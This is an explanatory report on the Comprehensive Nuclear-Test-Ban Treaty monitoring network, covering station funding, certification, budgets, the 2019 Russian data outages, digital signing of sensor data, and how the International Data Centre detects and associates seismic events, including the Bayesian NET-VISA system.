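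The treaty treats auxiliary seismic stations differently by making the host state responsible for their regular running costs, including physical security. The Commission pays only to authenticate the data and send them to Vienna. This arrangement works best where a station already belongs to a national or international seismic network with its own maintenance programme. A poorer country without such a network must find the money and technicians for a station that mainly serves a worldwide system.

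Many of these hosts have struggled, so the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have paid for repairs at auxiliary stations in developing countries and countries in transition. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations in 2025. The Secretariat also worked to stabilize stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka, and bought new equipment for Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. Donations can restart a broken station, but they do not give its host a regular budget for later repairs. The Secretariat has estimated the cost of sustaining all the auxiliary stations, and member states are still discussing how to treat them.

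### Agreements that get equipment through customs

A remote station may need a replacement part quickly, and the part often has to cross a border. In 2025 the Secretariat sent 350 shipments to 63 of the countries that host IMS facilities. If customs officers hold a shipment or demand import duty, the station can stay out of service while officials settle the paperwork.

Facility agreements are meant to prevent this. They are legal agreements or arrangements between the Commission and a host state that cover work at the stations, including maintenance and upgrades. They also grant or recognize the Commission's privileges and immunities, such as exemption from taxes and customs duties. The CTBTO says the exemptions and faster customs clearance have made repairs quicker and cheaper.

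At the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement and 42 of the agreements were in force. Indonesia's, concluded that year, was one of them. Many of the 47 hosts without an agreement in force still have working stations, so an agreement is not essential, but without one the Secretariat depends more on the goodwill of ministries and customs offices.

### How complete the network is

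At the end of 2025, 293 of the network's 321 planned stations and 14 of its 16 laboratories were certified. The table combines the CTBTO's construction figures for that date with its 2024 figures for data availability, the share of expected data that certified stations delivered.

| Station type | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction or contract talks | Not started | Average data availability, 2024 |
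|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 54 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 73 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 95.5% |

All of these averages were below the 98 percent that the Alaskan engineers had to design for. Infrasound stations came close, but primary seismic stations, which the system mainly relies on to detect underground tests, fell about ten points short. Certified xenon systems averaged 87.3 percent. The number of certified stations therefore overstates how much of the network is sending data on any given day.

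The total number of certificates was still 293 on 30 June 2026, according to the G-77 (2026), a negotiating bloc of developing countries. By then, data availability had risen for auxiliary seismic, hydroacoustic and xenon stations but fallen for infrasound and particle stations. IS54 was certified in October, completing the infrasound stations that the United States had undertaken to provide. This brought the total to 294 if no other station has gained or lost its certificate since June.

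Certification was much faster in the early years. The Secretariat certified the first facilities in 2000 and the 300th, counting laboratories, in 2019. Over the next six years the total rose by only seven. The abstract on the 300th facility attributes the slowdown to the remaining sites, which pose the hardest "logistical and political challenges". Engineers have overcome very difficult logistics in Antarctica, but they cannot start work in a country without its government's consent.

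At the end of 2025, work had not started on 13 stations: three primary seismic, three auxiliary seismic, four infrasound and three radionuclide. Because the treaty lists the sites, the Secretariat cannot simply choose a more willing country. In 2025 the CTBTO credited "political agreements" and outreach for progress in states that had previously made little or none. China's infrasound station IS16 received its certificate only that year, 29 years after China signed the treaty. Territorial disputes can also complicate the work. In 2026 the G-77 insisted that the construction, maintenance and relocation of stations respect the territorial integrity of states, though it did not name a site.

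### Repairing and replacing old stations

Many of the stations are now old enough to need new equipment. The Secretariat has kept costs down by running reliable components past their planned lifetimes and first replacing components that fail often or whose failure would put a station out of action for a long time. It warns that it cannot do this indefinitely. In 2025 it had 62 large replacement or renovation projects at certified facilities and completed 13 of them. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were likely to.

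The most difficult repair was to the main cable of hydroacoustic station HA8 at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, which connects the hydrophones north of the island to the shore. Before it could send a repair mission, the Secretariat tested the shore end, ordered a new section of cable and inspected a candidate ship. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced in 2026 that the repair was complete and that the network had full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were already certified at the end of 2025, when the northern cable was still out of order.

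The underwater sections of a hydrophone station are hard to repair individually. Engineers have successfully tested a prototype latch that would let them disconnect one hydrophone unit without disturbing the others. The Secretariat thinks the design could save money but must test it further before using it at a station.

### The budget and the unpaid contributions

The Commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 add up to about $3.15 billion. Of this, $558 million (18 percent) was for installing and upgrading stations. Most of the rest has gone on running and maintaining the system, analysing the data, preparing for on-site inspections and paying for administration, so even a finished network would need a large budget every year.

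In late 2025 the member states decided on zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, so the 2026 budget stays at the 2025 level of $139.3 million, with no allowance for inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the same sum will buy nearly 6 percent less in 2027 than it did in 2025. The $139.3 million figure understates the cost in dollars, because the Commission collects part of its budget in euros and counts each euro as one dollar. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the 2026 budget is about $149 million.

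Member states eased the problem by letting the Secretariat keep $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023 that would otherwise have gone back to them. The $12.4 million included $9.9 million for sustaining the stations. But one-off money cannot cover replacement costs that recur every year.

Late payment is a more immediate problem. The Commission had collected 95.4 percent of its 2024 dollar contributions by the end of that year, but only 84.3 percent of its 2025 dollar contributions by the end of 2025. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists 104 states that had paid in full and 20, including the United States, that had paid in part. By 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's contribution in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid in part, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The United States was on neither list,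 so it had apparently paid nothing towards 2026.

The United States has withheld money before. In May 2007 it lost its vote in the Commission after falling $38 million behind on its payments (The Washington Times, 2007). It was then responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, and officials in Vienna warned that they could not complete the network without the money. Losing its vote may do little to persuade a government to pay if it is already sceptical of the organization.

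By the August 2026 meeting of the Commission's verification committee, the G-77 was describing a "liquidity crisis" that had forced the Secretariat to take emergency measures. Members disagree about what to protect if cuts become necessary. The G-77 wants to keep a balance between the monitoring stations, the IDC and preparations for on-site inspections. The *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026) puts the stations first. Norway (2026) opposes across-the-board cuts, but accepts that "difficult choices may become unavoidable" and is ready to discuss how to rank the parts of the system.

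Choosing between funding inspections and maintaining stations is difficult because inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, whereas the stations provide data now. Spending less on preparing for inspections would protect current monitoring but leave the organization less ready when the treaty took effect. Delaying station repairs would save money for a while but risk longer outages later.

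### When Russian stations stopped sending data

In August 2019 several Russian stations stopped sending data for reasons that probably had little to do with money. On 8 August an explosion killed at least five nuclear engineers during a rocket test near Nyonoksa on the White Sea. Russian officials said the test involved "isotope power sources", while outside analysts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The explosion was not the kind of nuclear test the treaty bans, but any radioactive material it released could have reached the network's air samplers.

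Russia had seven IMS radionuclide stations at the time of the explosion, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). Four stopped transmitting within five days. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a computer simulation of where the wind might have carried the material. A Reuters report in the Fiji Times gives the dates.

| Station | Stopped sending data | Simulated arrival of the plume |
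|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the area simulated |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations at Dubna and Kirov had "communication and network issues". On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said instead that the accident was none of the organization's business and that handing over data from Russia's stations was "entirely voluntary". A CTBTO spokesperson told ABC News that handing over the data was indeed voluntary. The same day the CTBTO said that the particle sensors of at least one station were transmitting again, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019).

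The timing makes deliberate withholding likely but doesn't prove it. Three stations stopped reporting on the day the simulated plume arrived or the day before. Arms Control Wonk's *Guest Post* (2019) considered the odds of several independent detectors failing at once, but a single fault could stop several stations from reporting if they shared part of a communications network. Bilibino, in far eastern Siberia, also doesn't fit the pattern of stations ceasing to report as the plume approached. Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at the James Martin Center in California, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording and that Russia had stopped passing on the results.

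On 10 August the CTBTO said that four other stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion (The Moscow Times, 2019). They presumably picked up ground motion or sound, since the simulated plume was only then reaching the nearest radionuclide station. Such recordings could help to establish when the explosion happened, but investigators needed air samples to identify the radioactive material, and the closest IMS stations that could have provided them were not sending data. Stations further away could sample the same air only later, when it was more diluted.

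Critics in Washington have accused China of withholding data too. DiNanno cites a 2020 State Department report that said China frequently blocked the flow of data from its stations to the IDC, and he argues that the CTBTO should hold hosts accountable for keeping their stations running full-time. But while participation remains voluntary, the organization has little leverage beyond persuasion and publicity. Zerbo used publicity in 2019, when he named on Twitter the stations that had stopped sending data, and the outage drew more attention to the accident that Russia was trying to keep secret.

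## How data are signed and sent to Vienna

A state that runs sensors on its own soil has a motive to alter any recording that might incriminate it, and altered data would be harder to notice than withheld data, which leave a visible gap. IMS stations therefore attach a digital signature to their data, a number that the station computes from the data with a secret key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check that it matches the data.

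### Why the designers chose public keys

The simplest way to authenticate a message is for the sender and receiver to share a secret key. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the codes match. This protects two parties who trust each other against outsiders, but anyone who can check the data can also forge them. If the United States held the key to a Russian station, it could fabricate evidence of a Russian test, and Russia could dismiss a genuine recording as an American fabrication.

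Public-key signatures avoid this by giving each station a pair of keys. The station signs its data with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. Draelos (1996), in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended this method for treaties with many parties and wanted it used at all critical stations. Draelos worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that studied the security of the planned network.

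An earlier Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, describes what such a scheme must achieve. Nobody should be able to forge data undetectably, and no party acting alone should be able to weaken the others' confidence that the data are authentic. The parties should also be able to convince an outside arbiter that the data are authentic. A shared key does not allow this, because the arbiter cannot tell which holder of the key produced the message.

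### From the sensor to a signed frame

A seismometer produces a voltage that varies with ground motion, and a digitizer converts the voltage into numbers. Operators keep the equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that registers when someone opens the enclosure. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations include the switch's state in their data, while radionuclide stations send a message when it changes.

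The station then uses a hash function to reduce the data to a short number, which changes unpredictably if even one digit of the data changes. A hardware token, usually a small card, combines this number with the private key to make the signature. The token generates the key internally and has features that resist tampering. Coyne and colleagues add that the system reports any attempt to tamper with the key.

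Primary seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations send their data in frames that each cover a short period, typically ten seconds. In CD-1.1, the format that new stations use, a frame contains a subframe for each channel, so a seismometer that measures motion in three directions fills three. Each subframe has its own signature, and another at the end covers the whole frame. The *CD1.1 User Manual* from Guralp Systems, which makes seismic instruments, shows a ten-second frame in which one channel's 800 readings fit into a 600-byte subframe, along with fields for security status, voltage and the last time the clock synchronized with GPS.

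Each frame also has a sequence number, and the two ends exchange lists of the frames they have sent and received. If the link fails, the station's data are stored. The specification requires storage for at least seven days of data, at the station or at the NDC. When the link returns, the station sends new data first and then works backwards through the backlog, because 97 percent of its data must reach Vienna within five minutes.

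Engineers test these functions before certification. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes rehearsals at American stations in which Sandia staff cut the power, removed the GPS signal and changed the signing key remotely. They also checked that the station stored data during a communications failure and resent it afterward. Authentication was difficult to implement correctly at early stations, partly because the CTBTO had not yet given operators and manufacturers detailed specifications.

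Many stations now do this work with the Standard Station Interface, a CTBTO software package that collects, signs, stores and sends data. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, reports that more than 100 IMS sites used it in 2019. Common software makes stations easier to maintain, but a fault in it could affect many at once. In 2025 the CTBTO fixed bugs that could cause data loss. It was also installing the latest release only on newly deployed computers, to reduce the number of versions in use.

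Auxiliary seismic and radionuclide stations send their data by email. Radionuclide stations sign their messages with S/MIME, a commercial standard for secure email. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a test of this method on an American air sampler. Sandia's engineers signed messages at the sampler and verified them at a receiving centre, then replaced the sampler's keys by remote command.

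### Certificates and the people who manage keys

To check a signature, an NDC must know that the public key belongs to the station. It relies on a certificate, a signed electronic statement linking the key to the station. The station's key operator generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the CTBTO, which issues a certificate for the operator to install. The IDC and the NDCs fetch certificates from a shared directory and consult a list of those the CTBTO has revoked. In *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, the CTBTO announced a three-day course on these tasks for April 2026.

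Whoever issues the certificates could make a forger's key pass for a station's by issuing a false one. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (Draelos, 1996) therefore called for several parties to share control of key management, and *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (Craft, 1997) proposed a design that distributed trust. The CTBTO now operates the infrastructure, so states rely on it to issue certificates honestly. If a host country objected that its station had never generated a particular key, other governments would have to decide whether to believe the host or the CTBTO.

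Signature methods also become less secure over time. The standard that the CTBTO adopted in 1999 used keys of up to 1,024 bits and a hash function called SHA-1. Researchers later found weaknesses in SHA-1, and 1,024-bit keys no longer provided an adequate margin of safety. The CTBTO proposed moving in stages to the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which provides the same security with much shorter keys. It added ECDSA to the station software and tested it in 2018 at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine.

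The tokens also needed replacing. The preferred model cost more than €1,000, and in 2017 its manufacturer announced that it would stop making it. The CTBTO added support for a €56 alternative. Miljanovic and colleagues call the way stations handled keys and certificates in 2019 "a frequent source of deployment problems".

### What happens to one altered frame

A small example of ECDSA shows how the check detects a change. An elliptic curve provides a set of points and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The example uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeps only remainders after division by 17, and starts at the point G = (5, 1). Adding G repeatedly gives 2G, 3G and so on, and the sequence repeats after 19 steps.

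The station's private key d is a number, here 7, and its public key is the point Q = 7G = (0, 6). With only 19 steps, anyone can find d from Q by trying every possibility, but real curves have far too many steps for this to work.

Suppose a frame contains the readings 3, 8 and 4, and the hash is simply their sum, z = 15. To sign it, the token picks a random number k, here 10, and finds kG = (7, 11). The first coordinate gives r = 7. The token then computes

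s = (z + rd) / k = 14,

where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 19. (Dividing by 10 means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by 10. Here z + rd is 64, and both 64 and 14 × 10 leave a remainder of 7.) The signature is the pair r = 7, s = 14.

To check the signature, an NDC computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q and compares its first coordinate with r. For the original readings this is 16G + 10Q = (7, 11), so the signature is valid. If someone changes the 8 to a 9 on the way to Vienna, z becomes 16 and the result is 12G + 10Q = (16, 13). The check fails because the first coordinate is 16, not 7. The method works because (z + rd)/s equals k, so the NDC can compute kG without learning k or d.

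A sum is a poor hash function because someone could raise one reading and lower another by the same amount without changing the sum. The IMS uses the SHA-2 family of hash functions, for which nobody has found two inputs that produce the same hash.

*IDC Re-Engineering Phase 2 Iteration E3 Use Case Realizations* (Harris, Burns and Hamlet, 2016), a Sandia design document for the IDC's new software, lists four possible results for each frame and subframe.

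| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Validation succeeded | The signature is valid |
| Validation failed | The signature does not match the data |
| Unvalidated | The software has not checked the signature yet, or a key is missing or has expired |
| N/A | The data arrived in a format that does not support signatures |

If someone alters one channel in transit, the signatures on that channel's subframe and on the whole frame fail, while those on the other channels remain valid. The IDC does not use data with failed signatures to detect events, according to Sandia National Laboratories. An analyst would lose up to ten seconds of data from the station instead of seeing a false signal. If the station still had the original in storage, the IDC could request it. The IDC could not tell from the failed check who had changed the data or whether a software fault had caused the failure.

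In the same design, unvalidated frames still go forward for processing, and staff can check them later. Otherwise an expired key could remove a working station from the network. But a forged frame could influence the automatic list of events before anyone checked the frame.

### Attacks that leave the signature valid

A signature doesn't protect data from tampering before the station signs them. If a host country disconnected the seismometer and fed the digitizer a recording of quiet ground, the token would sign the false readings as usual. The host would not need to steal the key, because the token is already on its territory. An outsider who copied the key could sign forgeries until the CTBTO revoked the certificate.

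The switches on vaults and cabinets make such interference riskier, though a skilled technician might bypass them. The IDC can also check a seismic station by sending it a signed calibration command. The station verifies the signature, runs the calibration and reports back. The specification requires calibration to within 5 percent in amplitude and 5 degrees in phase, so the check would probably reveal a missing or substituted sensor. The station also reports whether its clock is synchronized and whether a calibration signal is on.

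The rest of the network is the most effective defence against a false seismic signal. Analysts can look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from other stations. Earthquakes large enough for many stations to record happen every day, and a convincing forgery would have to include each one at the right time and strength. The forger would have only minutes to add them before the data were due in Vienna. Even a perfect forgery would not stop stations in other countries from recording the nuclear test it was meant to hide.

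Radionuclide stations are more vulnerable, because a host could feed clean air into the sampler, and the next station downwind might not receive the plume until days later, if at all. Researchers are still working on ways to detect tampering with radiation detectors. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper by Li, Vavrek and Peisert on finding tampered gamma-ray detectors by comparing how different detectors respond to test inputs.

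Signatures also cannot stop a host from switching a station off. Sequence numbers can show that frames are missing, but not why. *IDC Re-Engineering Phase 2 System Specification Document* (Satpathi, Burns and Harris, 2017) distinguishes data that a station has recorded but not delivered from data that were never recorded because the station was down. The distinction matters in cases such as the Russian outages of 2019 because the IDC may still be able to recover recorded data. But if a host claims a power failure, Vienna may have no independent way to check.

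### The network that carries the data

A private contractor runs the GCI under a ten-year contract, the third since 1998. By May 2025 the network connected 273 sites, according to CTBTO's *The Commission's Global Communications Infrastructure IV* (2025). A typical remote station sends its data through a small satellite dish to a ground station, which forwards them to Vienna over a land link. In ten national subnetworks, the host state instead collects data from several stations at a hub and forwards them together. Signatures are especially useful there because the data pass through equipment that the host state controls.

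The GCI carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. That averages about 3.3 megabits per second for the whole world, less than the capacity of many home internet connections. Each station normally needs only 2 to 150 kilobits per second. Keeping the remote sites connected is the difficult part. Some have frequent power cuts or a history of vandalism. The local contacts who deal with simple faults may have to travel to the site, and they often lack the training to repair communications equipment.

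In 2025 the GCI was available 96.6 percent of the time, against a target of 99.5 percent. That is an average of about twelve days without a connection per site over the year. The CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance, including major renovations, at certain stations. Excluding those sites, availability was 99.60 percent, or about a day and a half without a connection per site. The figure that excludes them is the fairer measure of the contractor's work, but the overall figure better reflects how often Vienna could reach the stations.

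Stored data can fill many of these gaps later, although they arrive too late for the first automatic analysis. Long failures are more serious. The CTBTO's requirements for the next network allow up to two weeks to respond to a fault at a remote site, so a station with only the minimum seven days of storage could start losing data before repairs began.

The current contract ends on 30 June 2028, and the CTBTO wants a fourth-generation network in place by then. It is considering satellites in low Earth orbit and wants equipment that uses less power. After an outage, the network would send new data before stored data, so that a backlog would not delay them. It would also let every station and NDC switch to a backup site if the IDC in Vienna went down. Draelos warned in 1996 that the IDC could be a single point of failure.

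Suppliers must obtain their equipment and services from states that have signed the treaty, which rules out India and Pakistan. *Challenges of building a cost-effective, resilient and secure network in Today's world* (Mfondoum, Macauley and colleagues, 2025) lists quantum computing among the developments that complicate the network's design. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a station's private key from its public one, so the CTBTO would have to replace ECDSA before such machines became available.

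## How the International Data Centre turns signals into bulletins

The signed data that arrive in Vienna are mostly noise. Stations register many thousands of possible signals a day, and the IDC's software works out which of them came from the same event, where it happened and how large it was. Analysts then correct the results, and the final bulletin contains roughly 100 events a day. Air samples go through a separate process.

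### Finding a signal at one station

The software processes each station's recordings in blocks of ten minutes for seismic and hydroacoustic stations and 30 minutes for infrasound stations. It repairs or masks spikes and gaps, and usually drops a channel if more than a third of the block is faulty. It then filters the data into several frequency bands, because a signal can stand out in one band and disappear in another.

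In each band, the software divides the average size of the signal over about one second by the average over about a minute. For a station with a single three-direction seismometer, Coyne and colleagues give typical thresholds for this ratio of 3.5 between 1 and 2 hertz and 5 between 3 and 6 hertz. If the ground motion averages 2 nanometres over the minute and then jumps to 8, the ratio is 4, which counts as a detection in the lower band but not in the higher one. A second calculation then adjusts the signal's estimated start time by up to two seconds. The IDC assumes an error of about 0.7 to 1.7 seconds in these automatic times, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 seconds when an analyst picks them.

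The software also measures the wave's direction and its slowness, the time it takes to cover a given distance along the ground. A wave from a distant event rises steeply and reaches all of an array's sensors almost at once, so it appears to move very fast. At a typical array, the software labels a wave with an apparent speed of at least 11 kilometres per second as a P wave from a distant event. It labels a wave between 5.7 and 11 kilometres per second as a P wave from within about 2,200 kilometres, one between 2.9 and 5.7 as an S wave, and anything slower as noise. At a station without an array, fixed rules or small neural networks classify the wave from the pattern of its motion. Later steps can change these labels.

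### Deciding which detections belong together

The hardest step is association, which means grouping the detections at different stations that came from the same event. As many as 90 percent of detections are false, according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013). Up to half of all detections come from the tail of an earlier signal, where a new peak sets off the detector again. Suppose three stations each have 20 detections in the period when waves from one event could have reached them. There are 8,000 ways to pick one detection from each station, and almost all of these combinations match no real event.

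The IDC has run a program called Global Association since 2001 with only minor changes. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (Bobrov, Kitov and Zerbo, 2011) describes how it works. The program divides the Earth's surface into cells, with extra cells at depth where deep earthquakes occur. For each cell, it assumes an event happened there and looks for a matching detection at the nearest station. It uses that detection to predict when and from what direction the waves should have reached other stations, then gathers the detections that fit within set tolerances.

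One detection can end up in several candidate events, so Global Association needs further rules to settle the conflicts. For example, it rejects a detection if the magnitude calculated from that station differs from the network average by more than two units. The rules contain many parameters, which are difficult and slow to tune. The program also builds events only from stations that detected something. If a sensitive station close to a candidate event detected nothing, the program doesn't count that as evidence against the event.

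### Location and magnitude

When it fits an event's position, depth and time to the detections, the location program divides each mismatch between prediction and observation by the expected error σ, where

σ² = (model error)² + (measurement error)².

If the travel-time model is uncertain by 1.5 seconds and the measured arrival time by 1 second, σ is about 1.8 seconds, and a mismatch of 3.6 seconds is 2σ. The program stops when a further adjustment would move the event by less than half a kilometre and change its time by less than half a second. Directions and slownesses help locate small events that few stations recorded. But they are much less precise than arrival times, so analysts leave them out once more than six primary stations have supplied times.

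If the error estimates are right, the error ellipse around each location contains the event's true position about 90 percent of the time.

The IDC calculates mb from the largest wave in the first 5.5 seconds of the P signal, using frequencies between 0.8 and 4.5 hertz. This suits explosions but underestimates great earthquakes, which release energy for minutes. The Sumatra earthquake of 2004 had a magnitude of 9.3 on the scale seismologists use for the largest events. The IDC calculated an mb of 5.7 for it, and the US National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC) calculated 7.2. The two agencies' figures agree closely below magnitude 4, but the IDC's are almost half a unit lower for earthquakes that the NEIC puts between 5.0 and 5.9.

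### From the automatic lists to the reviewed bulletin

The IDC repeats the association step as more data come in, producing three Standard Event Lists (SELs). After the first list, it requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of each event, and from more distant ones that probably detected it. The second list is the first to include infrasound data, because infrasound travels slowly.

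| Product | When it appears | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SEL1 | 1 hour after the data | Events from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| SEL2 | 4 hours | Auxiliary seismic and infrasound data |
| SEL3 | 6 hours | Data that arrived late |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) | Target of 10 days now, 48 hours once the treaty is in force | Analysts' corrections |

An event must pass a points test, the event definition criteria, to appear in these products. Each measurement used to locate the event earns points.

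| Signal | Arrival time | Direction | Slowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First P wave at a primary seismic array | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First P wave at a primary station without an array | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Later wave at a primary seismic array | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Later wave at a primary station without an array | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hydroacoustic signal | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Infrasound signal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

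An event needs 3.55 points to enter the automatic lists, and 4.6 points and at least three stations to enter the REB. The stations can be primary seismic, hydroacoustic or infrasound. Two seismic arrays that each record a P wave give 3.6 points, enough for an automatic list but not for the REB. A third array raises the total to 5.4. Three stations that are not arrays give only 4.2, so the event stays out of the REB unless one of them also records a later wave, such as an S wave, which adds 0.7. Auxiliary stations improve the location estimate but add no points.

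Analysts review every event in SEL3. They correct arrival times, add signals that the software missed and delete events that it assembled from unrelated detections. Sometimes they separate two events that the software merged, or rejoin one that it split. They also search for events that it missed.

In the 1,200 days from 15 January 2018, SEL3 averaged 163 events a day, and analysts approved an average of 134 a day after adding and deleting events. Between July 2018 and July 2019, 56 percent of SEL3 events had no match in the REB. SEL3 also lacked 30 percent of the events in the REB, which analysts had to find by other means.

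The 56 percent overstates how many automatic events were false, because some were real but earned too few points for the REB. Such events go into a longer list, the Late Event Bulletin, so an event missing from the REB may still have been recorded by the network. The REB's event definition criteria date from GSETT-3, the trial network of the 1990s, and were meant to limit the workload. In a conference abstract, Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) report that the share of analysts' events left out of the REB rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 26 percent in 2022, as the number of contributing stations grew.

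### NET-VISA, the Bayesian alternative

In 2009 the CTBTO held a workshop to find out whether machine learning could improve its processing. One result was NET-VISA, which performs the same association step as Global Association but treats it as a problem in probability. Let X be a possible list of events and y the detections that the stations reported. Bayes' rule gives

P(X | y) ∝ P(X) × P(y | X).

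The first factor on the right is how probable the list was before anyone looked at the data. The second is how probable these detections would be if the list were correct. NET-VISA searches for the list that makes the product largest.

To calculate the first factor, the model of Arora and colleagues assumes that events occur randomly, averaging 4.6 an hour, and become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. It places most of the probability where earthquakes have happened before, but spreads 0.1 percent evenly over the globe to allow for explosions and earthquakes in new places.

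The second factor describes what each station should record. For 14 types of wave, the model estimates the chance that a given station will detect an event of a given magnitude, depth and distance. It also estimates how far the measured time, direction, slowness and strength are likely to differ from the predicted values. Separate parts of the model describe false detections and the extra detections in a signal's tail. The program learns most of these probabilities from bulletins that analysts have corrected, and for stations with few records it draws partly on the average of the others.

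The program improves one list of events step by step, because there are too many possible lists to try them all. It treats individual detections as P waves and works back to where each wave might have started. It then alternates between reassigning detections to the events that explain them best and shifting the events to fit their detections better. Each event's score is the probability of the data if the event is real divided by the probability if its detections are noise, adjusted for how likely an event was at that place and time. The program deletes events that score below 1.

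Suppose the matching detections give a proposed event a score of 20. If another station had a 90 percent chance of detecting the event but recorded nothing, the score falls to a tenth, or 2. A second such station lowers the score to 0.2, and the program deletes the event. Global Association would have ignored both stations.

On seven days of data held out of its training, NET-VISA missed 60 percent fewer events than Global Association without adding false ones. Its results in use at the IDC were similar. Between July 2018 and July 2019 it missed 14 percent of REB events, against 30 percent for Global Association. But 53 percent of the events it reported had no match in the REB, only slightly better than the older program's 56 percent, so analysts would still have many to delete.

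These comparisons treat the analysts' bulletins as correct. Because the analysts started from Global Association's list, the comparisons probably favour that older program. A separate check for 2013 used events whose positions seismologists knew to within 5 kilometres from other evidence. NET-VISA found more of these events than either Global Association or the analysts did.

A model that learns from past earthquakes might miss an explosion in a region with few earthquakes. The IDC examined this with North Korea's 2013 test, which scored 821.5 on a logarithmic scale even after losing 12.7 for its location. Across all events that year, the location penalty ranged from 4.4 to 23.8. That difference of about 19 hardly matters for a test that many stations recorded clearly, but it could matter for a small one that only three or four detected.

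Analysts have used NET-VISA as a second source since January 2018. After reviewing SEL3, they call up the events that only NET-VISA proposed. In the first 1,200 days of this practice, they approved 4.6 percent more events than in the previous 1,200, or about seven more a day. According to the CTBTO, Working Group B, the Commission's verification committee, agreed in 2025 that NET-VISA's list should replace Global Association's as the starting point for analysts. The approved version uses probabilities learned over a long period, whereas the earlier one updated many of them every week from the latest 60 days of analysts' results.

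NET-VISA forms some events that do not meet the event definition criteria. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos found that enforcing them reduced NET-VISA's performance by 5 percent, and they propose revising the criteria.

NET-VISA depends on the older detector, so it cannot recover a signal that never crossed the detection threshold. Its research successor, SIGVISA, works directly from the recordings. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that SIGVISA found many more small events than existing systems at the same precision and reduced the average location error by a factor of four.

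### Searching with recordings of earlier events

Two events at nearly the same place send waves along nearly the same path, so a station records similar wiggles from both. Cross-correlation uses the recording of an earlier event as a template and slides it along new data in search of the same shape. At each position, the software computes

CC = Σvᵢwᵢ / √(Σvᵢ² × Σwᵢ²),

where v is the template and w the new recording. If the template is 1, −2, 1 and the recording is 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, CC is 1, the highest possible value, although the new signal is ten times smaller. A recording of 1, 1, −2 gives −0.5.

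A real template has hundreds of readings from each sensor in an array. Random noise almost never matches all of them, and its CC is typically a few hundredths, so even a value of 0.2 can reveal an event. Bobrov and colleagues (2011) could find valid signals weaker than the surrounding noise. In earlier local and regional studies, the method had lowered the detection threshold by about one magnitude unit. They also tried the method on North Korea's first two tests, using the 2009 recordings as templates for 2006, and found a P wave from the 2006 test at the ARCES array that both the software and the analysts had missed.

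The similarity fades as the distance between the events grows, because the waves pass through different rock and reach the sensors of an array with different delays. For small and medium-sized events, little similarity remains beyond 50 to 100 kilometres. Of 250,000 shallow events in the REB archive, 98.6 percent had another within 50 kilometres, which suggests that templates could cover nearly all future earthquakes. They may not cover nuclear tests as well, since a state could choose a site where no station has ever recorded an event. Researchers have proposed artificial templates for such regions, but these would have to reproduce the effects of rock that no recorded wave has passed through. At an established test site, by contrast, recordings of past explosions make new ones easier to detect.

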